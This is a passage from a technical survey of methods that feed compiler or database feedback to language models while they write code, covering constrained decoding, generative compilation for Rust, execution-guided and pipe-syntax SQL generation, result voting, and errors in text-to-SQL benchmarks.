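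Type rules are harder to enforce than bracket matching. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the one behind generative compilation, describes a checker for part of TypeScript. In one example, `num` is a number and the draft ends in `parseInt(num`, although `parseInt` expects text. The checker blocks `, 10)`, which would pass the number unchanged, but allows `.toString()`, because a search through the available operations shows that this turns a number into text. In tests on writing and translating programs, the method cut compilation errors by more than half and raised the share of correct programs by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms.

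This kind of guidance needs a sound checker, one that accepts a token only if the program can still be completed validly, because the system cannot go back. But in the Rust draft above, even a perfect checker would accept `header`, since before the dot it could still be the beginning of a longer name defined elsewhere. The checker would then block the dot and push the model towards some unlikely longer name. The actual mistake is on line 2, which the model can no longer change.

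A sound but incomplete check can reduce the number of correct programs a model writes. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same TypeScript checker on the six models from the original study and got the opposite result, with unconstrained generation producing more correct programs in almost every setting. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them.

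The checker does not support calls to functions defined later in the file, although TypeScript allows them. In one task, the natural solution calls `isPalindrome` and defines it further down. The checker rejected the rest of that name after the model had written `is`, so the model completed the word as `isNaN`, an unrelated built-in function. The program passed the type check but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

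To test this explanation, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for a syntax checker with no false alarms. With that checker, the small model Gemma-2-2B matched the expected file exactly in 48.1% of cases, up from 31.3%. When they then made the checker reject the optional space before the equals sign, which doesn't affect meaning, the score of a much larger model, Qwen-3-Coder-Next, fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because generation timed out. They still recommend putting soundness first in constrained decoding, because its guarantee depends on it, and then widening the checker or training the model to stay within what it accepts. Their figures suggest, though, that the harm from an incomplete checker can easily outweigh the benefit of the guarantee.

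| | Compiling after the file is finished | Constrained decoding | Generative compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the check acts | At the end of the file | Before each token | While the model writes, often within a few lines of the error |
| Access to token probabilities | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Explanation for the model | Yes, often many errors at once | None | Yes, usually fewer errors |
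| Changes to earlier lines | Possible | Impossible | Possible, by starting again |
| Work for each language | Almost none | Rebuilding the language's checks | Writing a sealor |

Generative compilation needs only the model's output as it is generated, which commercial services already stream to users. The model keeps generating while the compiler works, and each new check runs on the latest draft. At worst, the system discards the few tokens that arrived during the check.

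The explanation in a compiler error seems to matter as well as the early stop. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) cites evidence that coding agents repair fewer programs when the type errors they receive have less detail, and constrained decoding gives the model no error details at all.

### Seven models and two kinds of task

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues compared generative compilation against two baselines, one with no feedback and one with ordinary feedback after each finished file. They did not include constrained decoding because they knew of no such system for Rust. The seven models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex to Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model.

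In the first task, the models translated C libraries into Rust, one file at a time. In the second, they wrote small command-line programs using recently changed library functions, which they had probably not seen in training. Both tasks were deliberately hard. The translation set contains the 20 libraries that remained from a benchmark of 100 after GPT 5.3 and Opus 4.8 solved the rest without feedback, so the error rates are higher than in everyday use.

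Both kinds of feedback were limited to the same number of rounds per task, either 15 or 20. With generative compilation, up to ten of these rounds could interrupt the model while it was writing, and the rest came after it had finished a file. This comparison is therefore fairer than the one between trace guidance and a single unguided attempt.

| Average over all models and tasks | No feedback | Feedback after the file | Feedback during writing |
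|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with compiler errors | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Programs that pass the tests | 26.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |
| Programs that compile but fail the tests | about 8% | about 20% | about 24% |

(The first row gives the published averages. The other two follow from the published results for each model.)

Most of the improvement comes from having any compiler feedback. Generative compilation, which gives that feedback before the file is finished, adds a smaller gain, but only from the fourth restart onward. For the first three restarts, waiting until the file was finished worked better because each report then listed all the errors at once.

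The researchers replayed 961 faulty files at the speed of a typical model, without asking for repairs, to measure how early errors surface. Generative compilation reported the first error a median of 3 lines after its source, compared with 14 lines for a simpler version that checked only finished functions and 89 lines for compilation at the end of the file. The average for generative compilation was almost 28 lines, well above the median, because it has to tolerate missing names. On average, it stopped a faulty file a third of the way through.

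Early reports are also shorter, averaging 5.5 errors against 13.8 for finished files. In a finished file, one mistake near the top can cause dozens of other errors, and some reports contained several hundred.

Generative compilation added less time than feedback given only after the file was finished, even though it restarts from the beginning of the file. It added an average of 135 seconds to generation without feedback, compared with 233 seconds for feedback after the file. Most of the saving came from models that needed many rounds. Qwen 9B's average time on translation fell from 879 to 357 seconds, while Opus 4.8 took about as long with either method.

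Qwen 9B became faster but otherwise improved little. Its compiler error rate went from 36.0% to 35.1% on translation and stayed at 43.3% on the library tasks. The share of correct programs on the library tasks fell from 48.3% to 41.7%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Qwen 9B used up all ten early restarts in 40.9% of tasks, compared with 2.1% for GPT 5.3 Codex. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that weaker models often repeated the same faulty beginning, and suggest that these models were not used to errors about unfinished files.

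Trellis handles repetition more forcefully. It goes back to a nearby statement instead of the start of the file, as *ROCODE* (2024) had already done in combination with program analysis. It then inserts a comment warning about the last error and blocks the final token of any continuation that has already failed. Blocking a token requires control over how the model chooses tokens, so Trellis loses part of what made generative compilation usable with commercial models.

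### Programs that compile and are still wrong

Apart from GPT 5.3 Codex, Opus 4.8 had the fewest compiler errors to remove. Its translation results show the limits of compiler feedback. Generative compilation cut its compiler error rate from 7.5% to 2.6%, but the share of correct programs rose only from 61.0% to 62.3%. These percentages are consistent with 228 attempts, which would mean that 11 more files compiled and three more passed their tests.

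The average gain in correctness, 3.5 points, also depends heavily on two cases. Kimi K2.7 improved by 14 points on translation, and GLM 5.2 by 18 points on the library tasks. In the other twelve combinations of model and task, correctness rose by a little over one point on average and compiler errors fell by about four points.

Under each of the three conditions, about three quarters of the programs that compiled passed the tests. The share fell slightly, from 77% without feedback to 73% with feedback during writing. Harder tasks probably explain the drop, since a program that compiles only after several repairs is likely to come from a task where the model makes other mistakes too. Still, there is no sign that compiler errors made the models better at working out what a program should do.

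Trellis shows the same pattern with agents that could already run compilers and tests whenever they chose. With Nemotron 3 30B, the model that benefited most, the share of files that compiled rose by 10.5 percentage points and the share of tests passed rose by 6.7. The share of tasks solved completely rose by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Agents that can already run compilers and tests may have less to gain from automatic checks, but they do not always use these tools. Across the three models Du and colleagues tested, 17% to 38% of attempts that ended with compiler errors included a faulty file that the agent never compiled after breaking it.

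Rewarding a model for passing the compiler can make it write fewer correct programs. Biagiola and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B with a reward of one for each program their type checker accepted and zero for the rest. In ordinary generation after this training, the share of its HumanEval programs that compiled rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but the share that were correct fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The larger Qwen model barely changed.

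Even without tests, a compiler can supply a lot of information that a model lacks. In the library tasks, 18% of the errors reported during writing were calls with the wrong number of arguments. The compiler could check these calls against the current version of the library, while the model wrote them from memory. The compiler can also enforce any requirement that the task expresses as a type. The Rust version of `first_unique` must return an `Option<char>`, which is either a character or nothing, so the compiler would reject a draft that returned a number or a string.

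But the compiler accepts the faulty version, because returning the first character of every string breaks no type or memory rules, and the signature doesn't require that character to be unique.

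## SQL: running unfinished queries

An unfinished Python program sometimes needs an added `pass` before it will run, and an unfinished Rust program needs a sealor. SQL queries are usually much shorter than programs, but most unfinished queries can't run because of the order in which SQL puts their parts.

### A query that begins with its last step

Suppose a library records its loans in a table named `loans`:

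| member | branch | title | days_late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | LDS | Dune | 12 |
| Amina | LDS | Emma | 3 |
| Boris | YRK | Dune | 0 |
| Chen | LDS | Ulysses | 0 |
| Dara | YRK | Emma | 5 |

Someone asks how many members of the Leeds branch have an overdue book. The answer is one, because Amina has two overdue books and Chen has none. In SQL:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT member)
FROM loans
WHERE branch = 'LDS' AND days_late > 0
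```

`FROM` names the table, `WHERE` keeps the rows that meet both conditions, and `SELECT` determines what the query returns, here the number of different members. A model could easily write `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows instead of members and returns 2, or `branch = 'Leeds'`, which matches nothing because the table contains branch codes. A model cannot infer the use of codes from the column names alone.

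A database processes the clauses of a query in a different order from the one in which they are written. *EXPO-SQL* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the logical order as `FROM` and any joins, then `WHERE`, `GROUP BY`, `HAVING`, `SELECT`, `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT`. The model therefore writes the last logical step of this query first. `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT member)` cannot run because it doesn't name the table that contains `member`. The draft first runs at the end of line 2, but it returns only the number 4, not the rows that would help the model write its conditions.

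Software can work around SQL's clause order. *SQLucid* (2024), a tool that explains queries to people, fills in missing clauses with placeholders such as `SELECT *` (all columns) and shows the table after each step. Lee and colleagues run finished queries clause by clause in logical order to find the clause that caused a wrong result. They use this method only to reward models during training because it requires the correct result for comparison.

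Some parts of a standard query are complete queries themselves. A *subquery* sits in brackets inside another query, and a *common table expression*, or CTE, gives such a query a name at the top:

```sql
WITH late AS (
  SELECT member, branch FROM loans WHERE days_late > 0
)
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT member) FROM late WHERE branch = 'LDS'
```

The database can run the bracketed query as soon as the bracket closes. The query returns Amina twice and Dara once, along with their branch codes. A model can get early feedback this way, but only where it has written a bracketed query.

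### Discarding drafts that fail or return nothing

*Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding* (Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that runs unfinished queries, from a time when the models that wrote SQL were small networks trained only for that task. The system uses *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable drafts at each step instead of one. At certain points it turns each draft into a runnable query, runs it, and replaces any draft that fails with the next most probable one.

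They tested this on WikiSQL, a set of 80,654 questions about single tables from Wikipedia. Every WikiSQL query selects one column, possibly with a function such as `COUNT`, and joins its conditions with `AND`. Because the form is fixed, the system can recognize when a partial query is ready to run. It first runs the query without conditions, once the model has chosen the function and column, and then again after the model adds each condition.

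The system discards a draft if the database cannot parse it, if it applies an operation to the wrong type of data (such as adding up a column of names), or if it returns no rows. In queries of this shape, no later text can fix a parsing or type error. Rejecting empty results is riskier because it assumes that every question has a non-empty answer, but it often works. When asked how long Joyce Jacobs had portrayed her character, one model looked for "Joyce Jacobs" in the `character` column. The query returned no rows, so the system switched to the correct column, `actor`.

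With five drafts in the beam, Pointer-SQL's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.3%, and Coarse2Fine's from 78.4% to 83.8%. A year later, Hwang, Yim and colleagues (2019) added the same kind of check to a stronger model in *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization*, which raised its accuracy from 86.2% to 89.6%. People scored 88.3% on a sample of the questions. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since WikiSQL has no joins or nested queries.

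The checks on conditions improved accuracy the most. Coarse2Fine scored 80.2% without them and 83.7% without the check on the function. Together, the checks cut the share of its queries with execution errors from 10.7% to 0.01%, but raised accuracy by only 5.4 points. About half of the failing queries therefore became correct, and the rest ran but gave wrong answers.

Whether the checks had to come early is less clear. On ATIS, a set of flight questions whose queries refer to six tables on average, Wang and colleagues could filter queries only after they were finished. One model gained 0.9 points, and they suspected that checking unfinished queries would have helped more. But another model gained 5.0 points from the same late filter, about as much as the WikiSQL models gained from early checks. Wang and colleagues did not compare early and late checks on the same model.

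### When an empty result is a dead end

Suppose that no row *r* of a table *T* meets the conditions *A* written so far. A further condition *B*, added with `AND`, can only remove rows:

$$\{r \in T : A(r) \wedge B(r)\} \;\subseteq\; \{r \in T : A(r)\} = \varnothing$$

If a draft query returns no rows, adding `AND` conditions, sorting, limits or inner joins (which keep only rows with a match in both tables) can't bring any back. The finished query will also return nothing, so when the right answer contains at least one row, the draft can be discarded. This makes the rule safe for WikiSQL's `AND` conditions in those cases.

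Other parts of SQL can turn an empty draft into a correct query. No loan in the library's table is more than 30 days late, so a draft with the condition `days_late > 30` returns nothing. It could still continue in any of these ways:

| Continuation | What the query then returns | Question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| `OR branch = 'YRK'` | The two York loans | Which loans are over 30 days late or from York? |
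| `UNION` with a query on a table of fines | The members who owe fines | Who has a loan over 30 days late or owes a fine? |
| Outer join with a list of members | Every member, with blanks for the loan | List all members and any loan over 30 days late |
| `COUNT(*)` | One row containing 0 | How many loans are over 30 days late? |

Errors can also go undetected in queries that count rows. A standard query puts `COUNT` before the condition, so the faulty condition `branch = 'Leeds'` produces a row containing 0 instead of an empty result. A system that checks only for missing rows will keep the query. Treating 0 as empty would catch the error, but would also discard the right answer to the last question in the table, which is 0.

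Some questions, such as "Which loans are over 30 days late?", can have an empty answer. Lee and colleagues list ten ways a result can be wrong, and one is containing rows when the right result has none. So the empty-result check is a safe rule for deleting drafts only in a narrow part of SQL and only for questions with non-empty answers. Elsewhere it can delete a draft that could still become correct. It would do less harm as a message to the model, such as "this condition matched no rows", which the model could ignore if that suited the question.

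### Pipe syntax and a vote after every step

Shute, Bales and colleagues (2024), in *SQL Has Problems. We Can Fix Them*, describe an extension of SQL, developed at Google, that follows the order of the data. A query starts with `FROM`, and each later step comes after a pipe, written `|>`:

```sql
FROM loans
|> WHERE branch = 'LDS'
|> WHERE days_late > 0
|> AGGREGATE COUNT(DISTINCT member)
```

Each step takes a table and produces a new one, so a draft that stops just before a pipe is a valid query. The first line returns all five loans, the first two lines return three, and the first three return Amina's two overdue loans. Shute and colleagues present this mainly as helping people write and debug queries. In February 2025, Google turned on the syntax by default for all users of BigQuery, its data analysis service (Chen and Shute, *Revolutionizing SQL with pipe syntax, now available in BigQuery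 and Cloud Logging*).

A step can read only the table it receives and any others it names, so the intermediate table holds everything the draft passes to the rest of the query. If two drafts produce the same table with the same names, the same continuation will give the same result on that database.

Borchmann and Wydmuch (2025), in *Query and Conquer*, used pipe syntax to vote during generation. At each step, their system samples several versions, runs each one, and keeps the version whose resulting table is most similar on average to the others. To measure similarity, it counts the matching cells in each column and divides the total by the number of cells in the larger table.

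This can penalise a correct query for taking its steps in an unusual order. For example, a query that filters the loans by branch first leaves Amina's two loans and Chen's, while one that filters by lateness first leaves Amina's two and Dara's. Eight of the twelve cells match, a similarity of 0.67, although the tables will be identical once each query has applied the other filter. Partial results can differ even more when a query joins employees and departments, because it can begin with either table. Borchmann and Wydmuch therefore added a setting called *patience*, which drops a version only after it has lost three comparisons.

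They tested ten open-weight models on BIRD, a benchmark of questions about large, realistic databases, with its queries and data converted for BigQuery. Each voting method had a budget of ten samples. Six of the models show the range, ordered by how far voting with patience beat voting on complete queries:

| Model | Single query | Vote on complete queries | Vote after each pipe | With patience |
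|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 11.6% | 14.8% | 22.8% | 24.7% |
| Codestral | 33.6% | 46.8% | 47.4% | 53.0% |
| Qwen Coder 7B | 27.1% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 44.3% |
| Llama 405B | 37.4% | 54.0% | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Qwen Coder 14B | 38.9% | 51.2% | 49.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama 70B | 31.3% | 51.2% | 48.7% | 52.0% |

Without patience, voting after each pipe did better than voting on complete queries for four of the ten models, worse for five and the same for one. With patience, it did better for all ten, by 0.8 to 9.9 points and typically by two to three.

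These gains start from a low base. The models knew little pipe syntax, and even with long instructions in the prompt they did much worse than in ordinary SQL. Borchmann and Wydmuch report a loss of 5 to 20 points, though some of their single-query scores fell further (Gemma 12B dropped from 49.7% to 21.6%). For eight of the ten models, voting on complete queries in ordinary SQL scored higher than the best pipe method. The two test sets differ slightly because some questions (fewer than 100) could not be converted, but this is unlikely to change the overall result.

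Shute and colleagues speculated that language models would find pipe syntax easier to write. That may come true as models see more of it in training, but in 2025 unfamiliarity with the syntax hurt most models more than early execution helped them.

### Python's trace guidance, rewritten for pipe SQL

Voting uses the intermediate tables to choose among steps the model has already written. Lavon and colleagues' method for Python, if adapted to pipe SQL, would instead show the model the tables before it writes the step. The adaptation given here is this report's own, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no published test of it.

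Suppose the model has written `FROM loans`. The system samples three continuations of two steps each:

```sql
-- continuation A
|> WHERE branch = 'Leeds'
|> WHERE days_late > 0

-- continuation B
|> WHERE branch = 'LDS'
|> WHERE days_late > 0

-- continuation C
|> WHERE days_late > 0
|> AGGREGATE COUNT(*) GROUP BY branch
```

They need no filler. If a continuation stopped in the middle of a step, the system would cut it back to the previous pipe. It then runs the draft with each continuation and records the table after every step:

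| Continuation | Table after one step | Table after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | No rows | No rows |
| B | Loans of Amina, Amina and Chen | Loans of Amina and Amina |
| C | Loans of Amina, Amina and Dara | LDS: 2, YRK: 1 |

These tables replace the execution traces in both the prompt and the guidance formula. When the model reaches the branch name, A's empty tables and the codes in C's last table should make `'LDS'` more probable than `'Leeds'`. The system doesn't delete A for returning nothing, so it can still answer questions whose correct result is empty. It then repeats the process for the next step, as in Python.

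With both filters in place, the new continuations might include `AGGREGATE COUNT(*)`, which returns 2; `AGGREGATE COUNT(DISTINCT member)`, which returns 1; and `SELECT member`, which returns Amina twice. The repeated name shows why the two counts differ.

The Python prompt also contained tests with expected outputs. The SQL prompt doesn't include the correct answer, 1, so the model has to compare the tables with the wording of the question. The system also has only one database instead of several test inputs. If Amina had only one overdue book, both counts would be 1 and the model couldn't detect the error from the tables.

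Another problem is that real tables can have millions of rows. The system would have to shorten them, and the first few rows might not include a repeated name. Adding the number of rows and of distinct values would help. Repeated runs are harmless because these queries only read data, but each run may take a while on a large database.

### Published systems that build queries in steps

A model can avoid the unfamiliar dialect by writing CTEs, which are ordinary SQL. *Reward-SQL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write each query as a chain of CTEs and ran each CTE as soon as the model finished it. In one example, where the task was to find cricketers' average runs per match, a model without this feedback joined an unnecessary table. The join duplicated rows and inflated the totals, much as `COUNT(*)` counts Amina twice.

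Their model reached 70.3% on BIRD, compared with 63.0% for a similar model rewarded only for its final results. But they also trained a second model to score the steps, and used its scores both as a reward and to choose among candidates, so the 7-point difference doesn't measure the effect of running the CTEs alone.

*Iteration Without Elaboration* (Lu, Yu et al., 2026) has the model call 15 operations instead of writing SQL, such as loading a table, filtering it or looking up the values in a column. The software checks each call, translates it into SQL, and returns the available columns or, on request, a preview of the rows. This is close to pipe syntax, but the model reads the results as ordinary text and can go back to an earlier table. *Chain-of-Table* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) had used a similar loop to answer questions about a table without producing a query.

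Lu and colleagues' system scored 84.5% on 498 BIRD questions with corrected annotations. The best of five more elaborate systems scored 85.3% but took a median of 54 seconds per question instead of 7.5. A language model judged the answers, so these figures are not comparable with other BIRD scores. On 200 questions about hospital records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% when it wrote SQL directly and 87% when it used the 15 operations. The operations also gave it access to the data, so the new notation alone may not explain the improvement, but an unfamiliar notation evidently need not reduce accuracy if it is small and software checks every call. Lu and colleagues found that repeated turns mainly helped the model match the words of a question to the right tables and columns.

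### Exploratory queries before the final one

A model can also learn from the database without running an unfinished query. It can run a separate, complete query such as `SELECT DISTINCT branch FROM loans`, read the codes LDS and YRK in the result, and then write the final query in standard SQL. *APEX-SQL* (2026) uses such exploratory queries to check which values a column contains and how they are formatted.

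*ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to run exploratory queries while reasoning. The model writes its thoughts and, when it needs information, an exploratory query between special tags. The system pauses generation, runs the query and inserts either the error message or the column names and up to three rows. The model then continues, and can repeat this exchange up to ten times before it must give its final query.

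The training reward combines several scores. The score with the largest weight rewards a final query that runs and returns the right result. Others reward the correct format, an exact match with the gold query, and the use of the right tables and columns. An exploration score is zero if the model repeats an exploratory query. If the final answer is wrong, this score rises with the number of exchanges, to discourage the model from stopping early.

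| Method | BIRD development set | Spider development set | Spider test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only, before training | 49.5% | 81.1% | 78.3% |
| Exploratory queries, before training | 48.6% | 80.0% | 37.0% |
| Reasoning only, after training | 60.8% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| Exploratory queries, after training | 63.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% |

(Spider is an older benchmark covering 200 databases.)

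Before training, access to the database did not help, and on one test set it more than halved the score. After training, access added 2.6 and 2.7 points on the development sets but almost nothing on the Spider test set. Both trained versions used the same model and settings, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although only the version that explored the database received the exploration reward.

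Sampling 16 candidates and voting on their results raised the BIRD score from 63.4% to 64.9%. The candidates branch from shared exploratory steps, which cut the time per question to 2.6 seconds, from 5.4 when the system generated each candidate separately. Without voting, increasing the results from three rows per query to eight raised the score only from 63.4% to 63.5%.

Dai and colleagues report that syntax errors on BIRD fell from 4.5% to 1.9%. If these are shares of all questions, the drop equals the 2.6-point gain in accuracy. The trained model would then have written about as many valid queries that returned wrong answers as it did without looking at the data.

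## SQL: judging a query when the right answer is unknown

A programming task often comes with tests, but someone asking a question of a database usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't supply one to check the query against. A model can learn from the data that the Leeds branch has the code LDS, but not what the person asking wants to know.

Suppose a librarian asks how late books come back at each branch. A model could reasonably write either of these queries:

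```sql
-- query A
SELECT branch, AVG(days_late) FROM loans GROUP BY branch

-- query B
SELECT branch, AVG(days_late) FROM loans WHERE days_late > 0 GROUP BY branch
```

| Branch | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| LDS | 5.0 days | 7.5 days |
| YRK | 2.5 days | 5.0 days |

Both queries run and return sensible-looking tables. Query A averages over all loans, while query B averages over only the late ones. Running more queries on this database won't show which average the librarian meant.

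### Voting by result

Without a right answer, a system can still compare the model's queries with one another. Borchmann and Wydmuch, who also voted after each step of a pipe query, did most of their experiments on complete queries in ordinary SQL. Their system samples several queries for the same question, runs them all, and chooses the one whose result is most like the others. Let *H* be the set of different queries in the sample, *c(q′)* the number of times the model wrote *q′*, and *U(q, q′)* the similarity of the tables that *q* and *q′* return. The choice is then

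$$q^* = \underset{q \in H}{\arg\max} \sum_{q' \in H} c(q')\, U(q, q')$$

This rule comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method in speech recognition and translation. It treats each sampled query's chance of being right as proportional to how often the model wrote it, and picks the query that would be closest to right on average. If *U* were 1 for identical results and 0 otherwise, the rule would be a majority vote. Borchmann and Wydmuch instead use the share of matching cells, as in their pipe experiments.

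For example, take the question "Which members have an overdue book?" and a sample of three queries:

| Query | Result | Similarity to 1 | Similarity to 2 | Similarity to 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `SELECT DISTINCT member FROM loans WHERE days_late > 0` | Amina, Dara | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.17 |
| 2. `SELECT member FROM loans WHERE days_late > 0` | Amina, Amina, Dara | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
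| 3. `SELECT member FROM loans WHERE days_late > 7` | Amina | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.83 |

No two results are identical, so a majority vote would end in a three-way tie. Ranking by partial similarity puts query 1 first, and it is the best answer here. But the measure matches columns by name, so two queries that return the same numbers under different headings would have a similarity of zero.

Borchmann and Wydmuch tested the method on BIRD with models from 2024 and early 2025. In the last column, a question counts as solved if any of ten sampled queries returned the right result:

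| Model | Single query | Vote on query text, 10 samples | Vote on results, 10 samples | Vote on results, 30 samples | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 34.3% | 43.6% | 48.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 44.1% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 54.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 52.9% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.6% | 61.8% | 61.9% | 62.1% | 70.9% |

Voting on results helped the weaker models most. With 30 samples, the small Qwen model slightly outscored a single answer from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (53.9%) at about a thirtieth of the cost. Voting on the text of the queries helped it much less, because a model can write the same query in many ways.

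All four models often wrote a right query that the vote then passed over. With ten samples, voting gave Qwen 7.6 of the 23.8 points that a perfect choice would have added, and GPT-4o only 0.8 of 10.6. (The ceiling is probably a little too high, since ten queries also have ten chances to match the right result by accident.)

Voting works when mistakes differ from sample to sample. One query might use a column that doesn't exist and another might join the wrong table, and neither result will resemble the rest. But the model is likely to repeat a misreading of the question. If the librarian meant overdue books only and the model averages over all loans in eight samples out of ten, the vote will pick query A, and a larger sample will only make that choice more certain. Consistent with this, voting cut DeepSeek Coder's errors in matching the question to tables and columns by 40%, but its errors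 in the logic of the query by only 11%.

Drawing the samples from different models should help, since the models may not share the same misreadings, but the gain was small, typically half a point to one point.

### Execution accuracy and its errors

The percentages above are *execution accuracy*, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the gold query on a test database. BIRD compares results as sets of rows, ignoring row order and duplicates, so queries 1 and 2 in the example would count as equal.

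A wrong query can pass this test by accident. Suppose the question is how many members of the York branch have an overdue book. The right query uses `COUNT(DISTINCT member)`, but `COUNT(*)` also returns 1, because Dara has the branch's only overdue loan. A single database can miss errors, just as weak tests can miss errors in Python code. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) add in *Taming SQL Complexity* that small test databases make accidental matches more likely, since many unrelated queries return nothing.

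The test can also reject a good query. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a request for "a list of customers" could mean their names, their ID numbers or both. But most evaluation software accepts only one gold query. They also found that implementations differ in how they treat columns, row order and empty results, so two published scores may not measure exactly the same thing.

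Zeng and colleagues argue that in business software, rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw. They therefore propose a weaker standard, under which two queries are equivalent if they will most likely give the same results in practical use. This is closer to what users need, but a person or a language model has to judge what is likely.

### Searching for a database where two queries differ

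Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, replaced the fixed test database with a search. Their system, SpotIt, takes a generated query and the gold query and looks for any small database on which the results differ. Formally, it checks whether two queries are equivalent up to a bound *K*:

$$Q_1 \simeq_K Q_2 \iff Q_1(D) = Q_2(D) \text{ for every database } D \text{ with at most } K \text{ rows per table}$$

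SpotIt starts with tables of one row and leaves the value of every cell open. It writes logical constraints describing what each query would return, adds the constraint that the two results differ, and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints. If the solver finds such values, they form a database on which the two queries return different results. If it proves that none exist, SpotIt allows another row and tries again, up to five rows.

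If every loan names a member, `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT member)` cannot differ on a single row. With two rows, the solver can give Dara two overdue loans from York, and the counts become 2 and 1. SpotIt then runs both queries on this database in ordinary database software, because its constraints do not describe every SQL operation exactly. Between 93% and 96% of the differences it found were real.

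Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this to ten systems on BIRD's 1,533 development questions, checking only the queries that had already passed the ordinary test. Execution accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The top-ranked system, CSC-SQL with a 32-billion-parameter model, fell from 71.3% to 58.8% and into third place. Finding a difference took less than four seconds on average, and most differences could be shown with no more than two or three rows.

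SpotIt can't show that two queries always agree. For instance, a query with `LIMIT 5` and the same query without it give identical results on any single table of five rows or fewer. SpotIt also skips queries with operations it doesn't support, and those queries keep their passing grade. It could handle about 95% of the query pairs on BIRD but only 51% to 61% on the harder Spider 2.0, where many queries use window functions (calculations across neighbouring rows, such as running totals). *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a related tool that generates several test databases and lets developers choose the assumptions, such as whether repeated rows matter.

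A difference between two queries does not show which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the differences for CSC-SQL. The generated query was wrong in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%, which leaves 64% where the gold query was wrong. If this small sample is typical, the system's errors account for only about 3 of the 12.5 points it lost.

### Gold queries that are wrong

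One question in BIRD is how many male users have posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The gold query counted tweets instead of users and set the threshold at 10 likes instead of 1,000. Zhu and Choi (2026) report this error in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*. They worked with SQL experts to check about 2,500 examples from BIRD's training set and corrected the gold query in 52% of those examples.

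The questions researchers use for testing have similar problems. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 263 of 498 examples from a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. These totals include ambiguous questions and incorrect background notes as well as wrong queries. The most common cause was annotators misunderstanding the data. In a separate random sample of 100 BIRD development questions, 41 gold queries needed correcting.

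*MCI-SQL* (2026) reports a lower figure of 412 corrected examples in the whole development set (about 27%). The figure is lower partly because the project kept the original gold query whenever the corrected one returned the same result.

These errors change which systems appear to be best. Jin and Zhu ran 16 systems on the 100 questions before and after correction. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.32. A hundred questions is a small sample for ranking 16 systems, but the rankings on the uncorrected sample and the full development set had a correlation of 0.85, so most of the change probably comes from the corrections.

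### Scores on BIRD and Spider 2.0

*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the BIRD leaderboard had reached 82% by August 2026. It also puts general models such as Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s. Those higher scores are probably on corrected questions, since two months earlier The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* had reported 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 80.0% for Google's specialised system.

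| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD leaderboard | Best system, August 2026 | 82% |
| BIRD leaderboard | Data engineers and database students | 92.96% |
| 498 BIRD questions, gold queries corrected | Zhu and Choi's trained Kimi K2.6, vote of 16 | 93.0% |
| The same, with questions and notes also corrected | Zhu and Choi's trained Kimi K2.6, vote of 16 | 94.2% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow leaderboard | Native mini, end of May 2026 | 90.31% |

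Zhu and Choi describe their result as human-level, but their model and the people answered different questions. BIRD-bench's *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* lists the human score, which is hard to reconcile with so many wrong gold queries. The hidden test questions may have fewer errors, or the people may have shared the annotators' habits.

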